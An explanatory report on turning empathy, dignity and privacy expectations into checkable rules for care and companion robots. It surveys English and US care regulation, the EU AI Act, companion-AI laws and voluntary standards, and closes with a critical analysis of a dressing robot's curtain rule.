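# Specifying and testing empathy-related obligations for care and companion robots

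## Empathy, care robots and what a checkable obligation is

Care robots help older, ill or disabled people with tasks such as dressing, meals, exercise or calling for help. Companion robots serve many of the same people but mainly provide company, conversation or comfort. Both work close to people who may be frightened, confused or half dressed, so the people who build and assess these robots expect them to be considerate as well as competent. An empathy-related obligation turns one such expectation into a definite requirement for how a robot must act when a person is distressed, when dignity is at stake, or when someone gives an emotional cue. An emotional cue is a verbal or non-verbal hint of an unpleasant feeling that the person has not stated outright.

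Researchers often write these obligations as SLEEC rules, which are rules for machines based on social, legal, ethical, empathetic or cultural norms. *Social, Legal, Ethical, Empathetic and Cultural Norm Operationalisation for AI Agents* (Calinescu, Cavalcanti and colleagues, 2026) describes the gap these rules are meant to close. UNESCO, the OECD and several standards bodies have published principles that AI systems should respect privacy, well-being and autonomy, but developers learn little from them about what a particular robot should do in a given situation.

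### What the robots do in 2026

ABC News' *A robot is helping an ailing couple stay in their home* (2026) describes Stretch 4, a wheeled robot that a University of New Hampshire laboratory is piloting in an apartment in Durham, New Hampshire. Several times a day, it rolls into the living room and asks Brian Marquis, who is 59 and has dementia and a traumatic brain injury, whether he wants to exercise, yes or no. If he agrees, the robot's screen switches from a face to a workout video. The robot also prompts him to eat lunch and drink water. Digital Journal's *'Alter-Ego'* (2026) describes Alter-Ego, a 1.2-metre robot in an Italian hospital that can bring a patient a bottle of water, guide patients to treatment or stand in for a doctor working remotely.

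ElliQ, a companion robot from the Israeli company Intuition Robotics, looks like a small lamp with a swivelling head, mounted beside a touch screen. It often speaks first, and it can greet a person who enters the room, suggest stretches, give medication reminders and help the user reach close relatives. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Forget Gen Z*, interviewed an 88-year-old widower who has lived with an ElliQ for about four years and likes it, though he sometimes has to tell it to leave him alone for a while. PARO and Joy for All are older companion robots in the shape of soft toy seals, puppies or cats. Their makers designed them to calm people with dementia (Berlinger, Ackerman and colleagues, 2026, *Building a companion*).

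Care and companion robots overlap. A medication reminder is a care task even when a companion robot gives it, so a rule about reminders has to work for both. Even simple exchanges with these robots raise the problem. The exercise question in Durham allows two answers, but Marquis might sigh instead, and someone has to decide what the robot should do then.

### The senses of empathy

"Empathy" is the name for several different things, and an outside observer can check only some of them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Empathy* separates four reactions that psychologists once ran together:

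- Emotional contagion is catching a feeling from the people nearby without registering where it came from, as when one newborn's cry sets off another's.
- Empathy proper also involves sharing a feeling, but the person who shares it knows that it concerns someone else's situation.
- Sympathy, or empathic concern, is feeling *for* the other person and seeing the suffering as something to relieve. It does not require feeling the same thing.
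- Personal distress is feeling bad on one's own account because another person is in trouble.

The entry also discusses cognitive empathy, which often means simply knowing what someone feels, by whatever route.

In medicine, empathy can also include communicating one's understanding, because a patient gains little from understanding that the doctor keeps private. *Teaching empathy and compassion to healthcare providers in palliative care* lists this ability as behavioural empathy, alongside the affective and cognitive kinds. It treats compassion as more than empathy, combining an empathetic response with a motivation to reduce the suffering and an action that follows. *Digital clinical empathy in a live chat* plays down feeling and defines clinical empathy as understanding and the capacity to communicate it. *Comparison of empathy profiles of medical students* gives feeling a larger place,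 treating sharing, understanding and concern as separate dimensions and adding the ability to regulate one's own emotional response.

For robots, four of these senses matter: sharing a feeling, understanding it, being concerned about it, and expressing any of the three.

Sharing another's feelings is hard to verify even in humans. Psychologists ask people what they felt, watch their faces and gestures, or record heart rate and skin conductance. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's supplement *Measuring Empathy* notes that people may report what they think others expect them to feel, and that the bodily measures may not separate empathy from sympathy or personal distress. A robot provides less evidence, because it has no pulse and its developers trained or scripted it to say things like "I feel sad for you." Concern is no easier to observe because it is a motive, and the same helpful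 act could come from kindness, habit or a line of code.

Understanding is different, because its result can be checked. The psychologist William Ickes films two people interacting, for instance in a waiting room, then has each of them watch the film, report their own thoughts and feelings, and guess the other person's. Independent raters compare the guesses with the reports on a three-point scale. Humans do badly, scoring between 25 and 35 per cent, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's supplement *The Study of Cognitive Empathy and Empathic Accuracy*. The same comparison would work for a robot. It would record "distressed", the person would report how he or she felt, and a third party would count the matches.

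People can score well on a test of empathic accuracy without attending to the person they are judging. In an influential test from 1949, pairs of people predicted each other's ratings on six personality traits, and critics noticed that stereotypes could produce high scores. Someone who assumes that Harvard graduates are self-confident may rate a particular graduate correctly without having paid him any attention. This is partly harmless in a robot, because the user still gets help if the robot reliably recognises distress from statistical regularities. But the robot may miss distress in a user who does not fit the pattern, such as a person whose illness has flattened his facial expression, and an average score can hide that failure. People's own accounts of their empathy are not a substitute for the test, since scores on empathy questionnaires show no significant correlation with accuracy.

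Expressed empathy, meaning words and acts that an observer can record as empathic, is the easiest of the four to check. *Between scientific capital and emotional capital* gives the example of a clinician who tells a worried patient "I can see why this would be concerning". A microphone can pick up that sentence and a rater can score it. A checkable obligation therefore has to concern what the robot expresses and does, or how accurately it reads the person. Whether a machine deceives people when it expresses what it does not feel is a separate dispute.

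### Empathy as a capacity of the designers

In *From Pluralistic Normative Principles to Autonomous-Agent Rules*, Townsend, Paterson and colleagues (2022) take a position that fits this restriction well. They describe empathy as the human capacity to recognize whether other people are doing well or badly. It depends on imagination, and they neither plan nor expect to build it into a machine. The people who design, program and implement the robot use their own empathy, in consultation with users, carers, lawyers and others, to write rules that the robot only has to follow. The robot may show outward signs of care without any real capacity for empathy.

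Their example is a robot that helps someone dress at home. A human carer routinely asks permission before starting, closes the curtains and makes sure the room is warm enough. The robot will do none of this unless a designer has thought about what it is like to be undressed in front of a window and has written down the requirement.

Townsend and colleagues list social, legal, ethical and cultural as the labels for finished rules, leaving out "empathetic". That makes sense if empathy underlies reasoning in all the other domains, although they mention "empathetic rules" elsewhere in the paper. *Runtime Enforcement for Operationalizing Ethics in Autonomous Systems* (2026) applies their method to a humanoid robot in a rehabilitation centre and adds the empathetic label.

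The main advantage of this position is that nobody has to settle questions about robot minds. Two inspectors can disagree about those questions and still agree on whether a robot called for help. The position also leaves responsibility with people, who can explain a rule and change it. Users and carers can object to a rule before the robot is used.

The drawback is that designers exercise their empathy in advance, so their rules cannot cover situations that nobody foresaw, whereas a human carer can respond to them. Townsend and colleagues concede much of this, writing that rules capture only certain features of a principle such as privacy, and that no one can be sure of having found every exception.

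Their dressing robot uses machine learning to detect distress in speech and facial expressions, so part of empathy, recognising how the person feels, is left to the machine after all. They do not dwell on the resulting difficulty, which is that a rule about distress will work only as well as the robot detects it.

*Between scientific capital and emotional capital* cites critics such as Halpern and Shapiro, who argue that separating understanding from feeling encourages "detached concern" in doctors. A robot that only follows rules is necessarily detached. Whether people fare worse with such a robot is an empirical question that can't be settled by reading its rules.

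### From an aspiration to an obligation

"Treat residents with compassion" is an aspiration that few people would reject, but it would be hard to prove that a robot had breached it. Townsend and colleagues show one way to make it more specific in a table on dignity in adult care. They match the principle that people should receive compassionate treatment and be able to take part in meaningful activities with the action of arranging rooms so that people can move about, for example by leaving doors open. Anyone can check whether a door is open, but an open door is only a small part of compassion, and it is wrong for a resident who wants privacy.

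A checkable obligation must specify more than a single act. Calinescu and colleagues give a rule for a robot that supports a person with mild cognitive and physical impairments at home. When the scheduled meal time arrives, the robot must inform the user within 10 minutes, unless the user is occupied, in which case it must remind them later. The table lists the parts of a checkable obligation. The last row is not in the rule, but without it nobody outside the development team could judge compliance.

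| Part | What it does | In the meal-time rule |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | The event that makes the rule apply | A timer reaches the scheduled meal time |
| Response | What the robot must do, or must not do | Inform the user |
| Deadline | How long the robot has | 10 minutes |
| Defeater | An "unless" clause that cancels the rule or replaces its response | If the user is occupied, remind later |
| Sensed condition | A value the robot reads when the rule needs it | Whether the user is busy with something it should not interrupt |
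| Evidence | A record that lets someone else judge compliance | Times of the trigger and the notification, and the reading for "occupied" |

Writing a rule out like this makes its gaps easy to see. The meal-time rule sets no deadline for the later reminder, so on its own it would permit a robot to delay the lunch reminder until the evening. A preliminary rule that Townsend and colleagues offer for refinement has more gaps. It requires the robot to call support by video when the user is distressed and fully dressed. The rule has a trigger, a condition and a response, but it has no deadline, no exception for a user who wants to be left alone, and no definition of how upset a person must be to count as distressed.

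Companies' own commitments tend to mix aspirations with checkable obligations. Berlinger and colleagues, two of whom work for Intuition Robotics, reproduce the company's code of ethics for ElliQ. The code requires the AI always to act in the user's best interest, which is an aspiration. It also commits the company to limiting how often the robot approaches the user each day. This is much closer to an obligation, but the code doesn't give the number an outsider would need to check it. Berlinger and colleagues also say that ElliQ should not discuss medication or medical details while the user has a guest. This prohibition has a clear trigger, so a tester could check it by asking ElliQ about the user's pills while a visitor is present.

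### Three questions that "testing" can mean

Someone who reports that a robot has passed its tests may be answering any of three questions: whether the rule is the right one, whether the robot follows it, or whether the person is better off. The answers can differ, as the meal-time rule shows.

Whether the rule is right depends on the people it affects and the purposes it serves. Ten minutes may suit one user, while another may find any reminder humiliating. Calinescu and colleagues address this partly through consultation and partly through formal checks for conflicting rules, redundant rules, and rule sets that permit harm or block the robot's purpose. The formal checks can expose these defects, but they can't establish whether this particular man minds being told to eat.

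Conformance means that the robot's design or the built machine behaves as its rules require. To check it, the engineer compares behaviour with the text of the rule, but the rule may be a bad one. A robot that announces lunch nine minutes after the timer, every day, to a woman who has already eaten, still conforms. A robot can also break a sound rule, for example because it classifies a dozing user as "occupied" and never delivers the reminder.

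Whether the person is better off depends on what happens after the robot has acted. For the meal-time rule, somebody would have to find out whether the user eats more regularly and finds the reminders tolerable. Calinescu and colleagues propose a process with five stages, none of which measures the effect on the user: specifying the robot's capabilities, eliciting the rules, checking them, implementing them and verifying the result. The process ends when the developers deploy the robot or cancel it. Cancellation counts as a good outcome if the robot would have violated human norms.

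That effect is still largely unknown for companion robots. Intuition Robotics' chief strategy officer told Quiroz-Gutierrez that ElliQ can help older people stay healthy and remain in their own homes longer. Testing that claim would require data on the same users over years. Berlinger and colleagues report that no such datasets yet exist for older adults' use of AI tools.

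## What laws and standards require

Few of the laws that now apply to care and companion robots were written with robots in mind. Care law applies to the homes and agencies that look after people. The European Union's AI Act restricts systems that read emotions, whether or not they run on a robot, and newer laws cover companion chatbots. Engineers have written standards specifically for robots and for machines that imitate empathy, but these are voluntary unless a law or contract requires them.

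### Dignity and respect in English care law

Regulation 10 of the *Health and Social Care Act 2008 (Regulated Activities) Regulations 2014* requires registered care providers in England to treat the people who use their services with dignity and respect. This includes ensuring their privacy, supporting their autonomy, independence and involvement in the community, and having due regard to characteristics such as age and disability. The Care Quality Commission (CQC), which regulates health and adult social care in England, publishes the text with guidance.

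The guidance is more concrete than the regulation. Staff should address people in the way they prefer and respect their right not to engage in communication. Providers should make reasonable efforts to prevent others from overhearing discussions about care, and must protect people's privacy even when they are asleep or unconscious. Any surveillance must be in the best interests of the people using the service. An inspector could apply several of these points to a robot as written. For example, a robot would fall short of the guidance if it announced a resident's medication in a shared lounge or kept talking to someone who had told it to stop.

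Inspectors also work from shorter statements of what good care looks like. One of these, CQC's *Kindness, compassion and dignity*, calls for providers always to treat people with kindness, empathy and compassion. It describes success largely through what people feel and believe, such as that staff will respond quickly if they are in pain, discomfort or distress. A companion statement in CQC's *Caring* commits providers to respond to people's needs in the moment and to minimise any distress. The evidence for it includes feedback from people, staff and leaders, and the inspector's own observation of staff practice, the care environment and equipment, including any robot in use. Neither statement gives a response time or defines distress, so both are left to the inspector's judgement.

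Regulation 10 is in force in December 2026, but CQC is replacing the assessment framework around it. New "key lines of enquiry" will replace the current statements, and CQC describes the accompanying rating characteristics as "an indication – not a checklist". According to CQC's *Piloting, testing and evaluation of new assessment method* (2026), pilots would run from June to October alongside existing inspections, with a final evaluation in November. Log my Care's *CQC new assessment framework*, a blog post by a software vendor, reports that CQC had completed 9,646 assessments under the outgoing framework by August. Because the empathy statement is being replaced, the regulation is a steadier basis for designing a robot than the statement's exact wording.

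CQC cannot prosecute a provider for breaching Regulation 10, but it can take other regulatory action. It must refuse to register a provider that cannot show it will comply. To rate a provider "good", CQC expects it to do more than the regulations require.

### Residents' rights in American nursing homes

The comparable American federal regulation, 42 CFR 483.10, requires nursing homes to respect their residents' dignity, recognise each of them as an individual, and give care in a way that maintains or improves their quality of life. In Appendix PP of its State Operations Manual, the federal Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS) tells inspectors how to judge whether homes comply. State survey agencies must follow the appendix (Consumer Voice, *Summary of CMS's Revised Guidance for Nursing Home Surveyors*, 2025).

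CMS's *Revisions to State Operations Manual (SOM), Appendix PP* (2025) gives examples of dignified treatment that an observer could check. Staff knock and ask permission before entering a room, and they get down to eye level with a resident who is sitting. They do not stand over residents while helping them eat, talk only to each other during the meal, refuse requests for the bathroom at mealtimes, or call people "feeders" or "walkers".

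Surveyors must observe frequently, on different shifts and in different units. They look at whether staff respond to requests in good time, explain the care they are giving, and try to learn the preferences of residents who cannot put them into words. If something looks wrong, surveyors interview the resident, the family or a representative. When they rate how serious a breach of dignity is, they must consider psychosocial as well as physical harm.

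In the manual's guidance on dementia, CMS describes a resident who tries to leave the building because she believes her children are waiting at the school bus. It suggests that staff walk with her without disputing her intention and ask about her children. A surveyor could reasonably object to a robot that told her, accurately, that her children are grown up and the door is locked.

These examples make the American duty easier to inspect than the English one, though both leave gaps. "In a timely manner" sets no numerical limit. CMS also says that its list of examples is incomplete, so a home could satisfy every item and still be cited for something else. The duty is in force, and CMS's *Revisions to State Operations Manual (SOM), Chapter 7* (2026) updated the enforcement guidance on survey teams, plans of correction and civil penalties in June 2026.

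### Who answers for the robot

Neither system treats a robot as something that can owe a duty, so the care provider is responsible for the robot's conduct. England's regulator, CQC, comes close to saying this in *Artificial intelligence in health and social care*, updated in May 2026. CQC says it does not assess or approve specific technologies. It examines whether providers meet the standards "regardless of technology", and it lists Regulation 10 among the rules that apply to AI. If a dressing robot leaves a man undressed in view of the corridor, the provider cannot satisfy CQC by blaming the manufacturer.

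CQC also sets out principles for providers that use AI. Providers must monitor the AI's outputs continuously, tell people what part it plays in their care, offer non-digital routes to people who need them, and have a way to report and investigate failures. An inspector could ask to see the monitoring records and incident reports. But the principles are general, and Islington Council's *Artificial intelligence (AI) in adult social care*, a handbook for the London borough's staff, notes that no statutory guidance covers AI in this field.

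The US regulation seems to cover a nursing home's use of robots, because it binds the facility itself and applies to both the manner and the environment in which the facility gives care. A nursing home might argue that robots are not covered, because CMS's guidance refers to interactions with "any staff, temporary agency staff or volunteers" and its questions for surveyors are nearly all about staff.

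CQC lists unclear accountability and liability among the risks of AI. An injured resident may have a claim against the provider for careless use, the manufacturer for a defective product, or both. In the European Union, the new Product Liability Directive (Directive 2024/2853) treats software as a product and counts medically recognised damage to psychological health as injury. Humiliation that falls short of a recognised condition would not qualify. The directive applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026.

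These inspections mostly don't cover robots in private homes. If a daughter buys a companion robot for her father and no registered agency is involved, CQC has no provider to inspect. The nursing-home rules also don't cover the pilot in the Durham apartment. Robots in private homes are still subject to consumer law, product safety law, any medical-device rules that apply, and laws on AI.

### Standards for emulated empathy

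The Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE), a professional body that publishes technical standards, has two documents on "emulated empathy", its term for machines that detect, respond to or simulate emotional states. The first is IEEE 7014, the *Standard for Ethical Considerations in Emulated Empathy in Autonomous and Intelligent Systems*, published in June 2024. It covers the design, use and withdrawal of such systems in general, so it applies both to robots that read faces and to robots that only act sympathetic. IEEE says the standard is meant to give practical guidance that puts human flourishing first and protects users from bias, abuse or exploitation.

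In Technology and Society's *Emulated Empathy and Ethics in Action* (2021), members of the group that drafted the standard explain that they did not want to prescribe one correct set of ethics, but worried that vague guidance would be ineffective or serve as "ethical whitewashing". They combined normative guidance with tools for self-assessment. A developer can therefore produce a record of having worked through the standard, and an auditor can check that the record exists, but this does not establish whether the robot treats people well.

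Before publication, Ben Bland, who chaired the group, described its main concerns in IEEE's *How do you feel about machines that can read your emotions?* They included meaningful consent, limits on the use of intimate data, and cultural differences in how people express emotion. He also wrote that makers are responsible for explaining how a system selects emotional data, builds a model of someone's state and acts on it. This last requirement is the easiest to audit, because someone can compare the written explanation with the software.

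The second document, IEEE 7014.1, extends IEEE 7014 to general-purpose AI that companies market as companions, assistants or "empathic partners". IEEE's standards board approved it in February 2026 (IEEE, *Approved Draft Recommended Practice for Ethical Considerations of Emulated Empathy*, 2026), and MyStandards' *IEEE 7014.1-2026* (2026) lists 12 June as the publication date. Its scope includes a talking companion robot built on a large language model but does not seem to include a robotic seal that purrs, though IEEE 7014 may still cover the seal.

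IEEE 7014.1 is a "recommended practice", and in IEEE's usage such documents say what people should do, where a full standard can say what they shall do. Emotional AI Lab's *The first ethical standard for AI companions* counts 29 recommendations, on subjects that include deception, emotional dependency, flattery, crisis situations and the protection of vulnerable users. They differ a good deal in how far an outsider could test them:

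- A tester can check honesty about being a machine by asking the robot whether it is a person, in several wordings and on several days.
- The lab's summary says that AI performs care and does not feel it, and that design should not blur the two. A tester could search transcripts for sentences in which the robot claims to feel something, though tone of voice and a drooping head are harder to score.
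- An auditor can examine whether a company has evidence for what it claims the system understands.
- "Design for wellbeing, not time-on-app" is advice until someone chooses a measure of well-being and a limit on use.

The lab promotes the document as a benchmark that courts and regulators can cite. They could, but the lab has an interest in saying so, since its own Andrew McStay chaired the working group. His *Emulated Empathy* (2025) argues more modestly for combining soft law (guidance without legal force) with regulatory safeguards. Both IEEE documents are active in December 2026, and neither gives an inspector power to enter a building or stop a sale.

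### Robot standards and psychological harm

BS 8611:2023, a British guide to the ethical design and application of robots, counts damage to psychological well-being as an ethical harm. It recommends that designers identify "ethical hazards" in the way that safety engineers identify sharp edges, then assess and reduce the risk. These hazards include deception, loss of privacy and over-reliance on the robot. The evidence of compliance would be a written risk assessment with the measures taken. BS 8611 contains recommendations and sets no pass mark, so a manufacturer cannot truthfully claim that a laboratory used it to certify a robot as kind.

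ISO 13482 is the main international safety standard for personal care robots. The 2014 edition covers mobile servant robots, robots that physically assist a person and robots that carry one, and a revision widens the scope to service robots generally. Engineers can test much of it with instruments, including whether the robot stops in time, how hard it presses and whether it tips over. The standard partly covers discomfort, through hazards from stress, posture and usage, but it has no test for humiliation, deception or emotional dependence. ISO 31101, published in 2023, sets requirements for safety management systems in organisations that run services with robots. A care home could adopt it, but it is also mainly about physical safety.

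In 2025, the International Electrotechnical Commission published IEC 63310, which gives functional performance criteria for robots that support older people in a connected home. The criteria cover functions such as health monitoring, communication and help with daily tasks. A laboratory can use them to test whether a robot places an emergency call, but not whether the frightened person who triggered the call felt looked after.

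All of these standards are voluntary by default. They gain legal weight when a purchaser writes them into a contract or a legislator treats conformity as evidence of meeting a legal duty. An ISO 13482 certificate is very little evidence of protection against psychological harm, so a care provider that wants such protection would have to ask for BS 8611 or the IEEE documents as well.

### Emotion recognition under the EU AI Act

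The AI Act defines an emotion recognition system as one that identifies or infers people's emotions or intentions from biometric data, such as their face, voice or movements. Its recitals exclude physical states such as pain and fatigue. They also exclude detecting an obvious expression, such as a smile, unless the system infers an emotion from it. A robot that classifies a grimace as pain may therefore be outside the definition, while one that records "user distressed" from the same grimace is inside it.

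Words are not biometric data, so a robot that infers sadness only from a transcript would probably also fall outside the law, even though the person speaking to it would hardly notice the difference. *Soft law for unintentional empathy* raises a related problem. Some systems respond empathically without labelling an emotion, so a law based on such labels fits them poorly.

Article 50 of the Act creates two relevant duties. Providers, the companies that develop an AI system or sell it under their own name, must make sure people know they are interacting with AI. Deployers, such as a care home that uses a robot, must inform the people exposed to emotion recognition. The European Commission drew the same division when it consulted on the rules, as PubAffairs Bruxelles' *Commission opens consultation on draft guidelines for AI transparency obligations* reports. The duties apply whether or not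 the Act classes a system as high-risk, as Hogan Lovells' *The European Commission issues draft guidelines on the transparency requirements* explains.

Both duties have applied since 2 August 2026, according to the European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026). Stephenson Harwood's *EU AI Act Update* says the guidelines are not binding but should shape enforcement by national market surveillance authorities. Those authorities could ask a care home to show the notice it gave residents and say when it gave it.

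A provider need not tell people that they are dealing with AI where this is obvious to a reasonably well-informed and observant person in the circumstances. Under the recitals, however, providers should take account of people who are vulnerable because of age or disability when the system is meant for them, and should provide information in accessible formats. A resident with dementia may mistake a talking robot for a visitor, even if it is a metre-high machine on wheels. A written notice at admission would be weak evidence that such a resident knows the robot is reading her face.

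The Act's rules for high-risk AI also cover emotion recognition and would set requirements for risk management, data quality and human oversight, but they do not yet apply. Mayer Brown (2026) reports that an amending law, the Digital Omnibus, postponed them so that harmonised standards could be ready first. Ropes & Gray's *You talkin to me* gives August 2028 as the new date for some AI inside regulated products, including robot-assisted surgical devices. In December 2026, the duty to inform is therefore in force without most of the duties that would make emotion recognition more reliable.

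### When the robot also sees staff

Since February 2025, Article 5 of the AI Act has prohibited the use of AI to infer emotions in workplaces and schools, with an exception for systems intended for medical or safety reasons. A company that breaches this ban can be fined up to 35 million euros or 7 per cent of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

A care home is a workplace as well as a residence, so the EU's ban on emotion recognition in workplaces, read literally, could cover everyone in the building. The Commission's February 2025 guidelines on prohibited practices interpret the ban more narrowly, as a protection for workers. Under the guidelines, for example, a call centre may track its customers' emotions. On this interpretation, a care home may use a robot to look for distress in residents' faces, provided that it informs them and complies with data protection law.

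A carer who leans into the camera's view to adjust a pillow is in a different position, because if the robot assigns her an emotion, the home is inferring the emotions of a worker at work. The medical exception fits poorly, because any medical purpose the robot has concerns the resident. The Commission also reads the exception narrowly and does not extend it to general monitoring of stress or well-being at work. Even if nobody intended to monitor the carer, that does not help much, because the Commission's guidelines allow shops and banks to use cameras to spot suspicious customers only if the system does not track employees.

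The home therefore needs a robot that does not analyse staff, which is difficult. The robot could recognise enrolled residents and discard every other face before it estimates any emotion, but identifying people by their faces would bring it under the strict data protection rules on biometric data. Staff could instead wear a badge that makes the robot ignore them. The robot could also read emotions only when a resident is alone, but it would then miss distress that a carer causes. Deleting the emotion label afterwards protects staff less because the system has already made the inference.

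An inspector could test any of these designs by asking a carer to look upset while walking past the robot, then examining the logs and intermediate data. A label such as "angry" attached to the carer would be strong evidence of a breach, which would be more serious if a manager could see the label.

The same problem arises in private homes when a paid carer visits. The Act has a gap here because it exempts individuals who use AI for purely personal purposes from the duties of deployers. An agency that supplied the robot would have to tell the carer that it reads faces, but the father's family would not.

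### Companion-AI laws in California, New York and China

Laws on companion AI come closer than care law to requiring a particular response to distress, though they focus on suicide and self-harm. California's Senate Bill 243, in force since January 2026, applies to operators who make "companion chatbots" available. It defines these as AI systems with a natural-language interface that give human-like responses and can meet a user's social needs over repeated interactions. Operators must have a protocol to prevent content about suicide or self-harm, refer users who express such thoughts to a crisis service, and publish the protocol's details. They must also disclose that the chatbot is artificial if a reasonable person could mistake it for a human.

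From July 2027, operators must also report each year how many crisis referrals they made. Nobody inspects operators in the meantime, but anyone injured by a violation can sue for damages of at least $1,000 per violation.

The law's definition does not mention a body, and one of its exceptions suggests that hardware can count. The exception excludes stand-alone voice-assistant speakers only if they neither sustain a relationship nor produce output likely to elicit an emotional response. ElliQ speaks first and keeps a user company for years, so it looks much more like a covered product than an excluded speaker. PARO falls outside the definition because it has no natural-language interface.

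New York's law, Article 47 of the General Business Law, took effect in November 2025. It applies to systems that remember earlier sessions, ask unprompted questions about emotions and sustain a dialogue about personal matters. A talking robot that does all three is covered, but one that only reminds people to drink water is not. The operator must make reasonable efforts to detect suicidal thoughts or self-harm and refer the user to a crisis service. The system must also tell the user, aloud or in writing, that it is not human. It must do this at the start of an interaction (though no more than once a day) and at least every three hours while the interaction continues. The attorney general enforces the law and can seek penalties of up to $15,000 a day.

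Neither law does much about dependence among older people. California requires operators to remind users every three hours to take a break, but only users they know to be minors. Emotional AI Lab notes that New York has also moved to bar companion bots for minors. Isolated older users get the crisis referral and the disclosure, but neither law limits how long they can talk to the machine.

Emotional AI Lab lists China among the countries that have rules on anthropomorphism. The draft that the Cyberspace Administration of China published in December 2025 covered products and services that simulate human personality and interact emotionally with the public through text, sound, video or other means, which is broad enough to include robots. The draft required providers to tell users that they were dealing with AI, remind them to pause after two hours of continuous use, and assess their emotional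 state and dependence. It also required a human to take over the conversation and contact a guardian or emergency contact if a user spoke explicitly of suicide.

The draft told providers to help older users name an emergency contact and forbade services that imitate those users' relatives. It also barred providers from designing services with the goal of replacing social interaction. A tester can easily time the two-hour reminder, but a design goal is much harder to establish unless an investigator finds it in a company's internal documents.

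The table sorts the main duties by how their drafters stated them. Some of the acts still lack a deadline or a threshold. The next step for a robot's designers is to turn the values into rules.

| Source and status in December 2026 | Who is bound; who checks | Stated as observable acts | Stated as values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regulation 10, England: in force | Registered care provider; CQC | Use the preferred form of address; keep care discussions out of others' hearing | Dignity, respect, compassion, autonomy |
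| 42 CFR 483.10 and Appendix PP, US: in force | Nursing home; state surveyors | Knock before entering; sit at eye level; explain the care; answer requests (no time limit given) | Dignified existence, individuality, self-worth |
| AI Act, Articles 5 and 50, EU: in force; high-risk rules postponed | Providers and deployers; market surveillance authorities | Disclose AI and emotion recognition; do not infer workers' emotions without a medical or safety reason | Clarity and accessibility of the notice |
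| Senate Bill 243, California: in force | Operator; injured users through the courts | Publish a crisis protocol; refer to a crisis service; disclose AI where users could be misled | Little beyond "reasonable" measures |
| Article 47, New York: in force | Operator; attorney general | Disclose at the start and every three hours; refer to a crisis service | "Reasonable efforts" to detect risk |
| Anthropomorphic AI rules, China: terms from the 2025 draft | Provider; Cyberspace Administration and other authorities | Remind after two hours; human takeover when a user speaks of suicide; no imitation of older users' relatives | No design aim of replacing social contact |
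| IEEE 7014 and 7014.1: active, voluntary | Developers who adopt them; self-assessment or a hired auditor | Say that the system is a machine; document how it uses emotional data | Flourishing, well-being, no exploitation of emotion |
| BS 8611: voluntary guide | Designers who adopt it; purchaser or auditor | Record ethical hazards and the measures against them | Psychological well-being, trust, respect for culture |
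| ISO 13482 and IEC 63310: voluntary unless law or contract adopts them | Manufacturers; test laboratories | Stop safely; limit force; perform functions such as an emergency call | Little on dignity or distress |

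## From a principle such as dignity to a rule

Regulation 10 requires English care providers to treat people with dignity, but it does not specify whether a dressing robot should open the curtains when the person it is dressing asks. Townsend and colleagues propose a five-stage method for deciding such questions. Users, carers, lawyers, ethicists and developers identify the principles relevant to the robot's job, match those principles to things the robot can do, look for ways each draft rule could cause harm, settle conflicts between principles by adding exceptions, and recheck the amended rule for new problems. Calinescu and colleagues suggest this method for the elicitation stage of their longer process, so a mistake here can carry through to everything engineers check later.

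### Naming the principles

The list of principles begins with seven basic duties proposed by W. D. Ross, a twentieth-century British philosopher: to keep promises, make amends, show gratitude, avoid harm, do good, improve oneself and be just. Townsend and colleagues expect different duties to matter most in different settings, so they leave the ranking to the stakeholders. They also add principles from law, professional codes, religious teaching and custom. For the dressing robot, they choose benefiting the user, avoiding physical and psychological harm, respecting autonomy and protecting privacy.

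A single principle can call for quite different acts. Leaving doors open, their example of compassion, is one of five acts that Townsend and colleagues derive from dignity in adult care, one for each kind of norm:

| Kind of norm | What dignity involves | Example act |
|---|---|---|
| Social | Respect for the person's identity | Use the title the person prefers, such as Dr or Rabbi |
| Legal | Privacy, autonomy, independence and involvement in the community (Regulation 10) | Keep sensitive information from others unless the person permits disclosure |
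| Ethical | A choice of care and support | Let people do what they prefer to do themselves, such as making tea |
| Empathetic | Compassion and meaningful activity | Make it easy to move about, for example by leaving doors open |
| Cultural | Help with keeping up a religious way of life | Include religious vestments in the dressing routine |

These acts can conflict. An open door helps a resident move about, but it also lets people in the corridor overhear information that the robot must keep confidential. Designers can therefore face conflicting requirements from dignity alone.

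### Matching principles to what the robot can do

Autonomy is too abstract to program, so the stakeholders look for concrete proxies, such as the user's assent and the user's power to give the robot instructions. For privacy, the proxies are keeping an undressed user out of view and handling personal data properly.

Developers then list the robot's capabilities. The dressing robot can pick up and handle clothes, understand speech, talk, and connect the user to a support team. It can also use the home automation system to switch the lights on and off and open or close the curtains.

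The stakeholders consider how each capability could serve or threaten each proxy. A motion sensor that uses a camera raises more privacy concerns than one that uses infrared. With voice-only calls, the robot can summon help for a distressed user without showing the support team a user who may be half dressed. When a capability affects a proxy, the stakeholders can write a preliminary rule, for example that the robot should tell the user when it cannot find a garment.

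Designers cannot write a usable rule about something the robot cannot do or detect. They can add the missing capability, or remove one that causes trouble. Calinescu and colleagues recommend that designers stop developing the robot if they never reach a stable combination of capabilities and rules.

### The curtain rule

Townsend and colleagues' main example begins with the preliminary rule that the robot opens the curtains when the user tells it to. But people outside may then see the user undressed. The robot ought to follow the instruction and ought to protect the user's privacy, and it cannot do both. The stakeholders decide which principle is more important in this setting and add a defeater, an "unless" clause, to the rule. They then recheck the longer rule, find that a refusal might badly upset the user, and add another defeater.

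| Rule at each step | What gains | What loses |
|---|---|---|
| Open the curtains on request | Autonomy | Privacy, if the user is undressed |
| Unless the user is undressed: keep them closed and explain why | Privacy, and openness about the robot's reasons | Autonomy and psychological health |
| Unless the user is also highly distressed: open them | Autonomy and psychological health | Privacy |

In principle, stakeholders decide at every step. In this example, Townsend and colleagues, who call their work a proof of concept, make the choices themselves to demonstrate the method. They report no panel of users or carers who agreed that distress should outweigh privacy. The woman being dressed can only ask for the curtains to be opened. She has no say in the exceptions, and the robot applies a ranking that other people chose.

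Under the finished rule, the robot refuses when an undressed woman calmly asks for the curtains to be opened, but obeys if she becomes highly distressed. Her wishes count for less when she is composed and probably best able to judge whether she minds being seen. A user who learns this also has a reason to become upset, or to act upset. Townsend and colleagues count the last step, where the robot obeys, as a gain for autonomy, but the robot is responding to her distress, since it refused the same request when she was calm.

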